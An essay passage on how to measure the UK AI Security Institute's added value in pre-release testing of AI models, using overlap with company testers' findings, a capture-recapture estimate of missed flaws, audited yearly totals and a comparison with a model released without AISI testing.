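Even an accurate count of the flaws AISI finds can exaggerate its contribution, because the company might have found some of them itself. Suppose a company's own testers find 40 flaws in a new model. AISI, working separately, finds 30, but 12 of those are also on the company's list, so AISI has added only 18.

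The overlap would also help to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. AISI found 12 of the 40 flaws the company found, or 30 per cent. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the model, its 30 would imply a total of about 100. The two teams found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 would remain. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate is probably too low here, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone.

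To do this calculation, AISI and the company would each need a dated list of what it had found before they shared results. A fair test of influence would also record how serious AISI considered each flaw, what it recommended, what the company did and when, and whether the fix still worked when AISI retested it. Recommendations the company rejected would matter most, particularly any to delay a launch.

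AISI could publish yearly totals, rather than the whole list, of serious flaws that companies fixed before release, fixed later or did not fix. An outside auditor could check the totals against the confidential records, much as the National Audit Office examined the Vaccine Taskforce's contracts. For advice to ministers, the equivalent record would be the draft policy from before AISI gave its view, with a note of what changed afterwards. Officials could release these papers after a few years if they were too sensitive to publish immediately.

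Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations tested before its release, offers another way to measure AISI's contribution. If AISI has tested that version since regaining access, it could count the serious flaws Anthropic and the American testers missed. Many such flaws would suggest that AISI's earlier tests had prevented real problems, while few would suggest that others could do much of the same work. One model would not settle the question, but it would be a rare chance to see what happens when a company releases a model without AISI's help.
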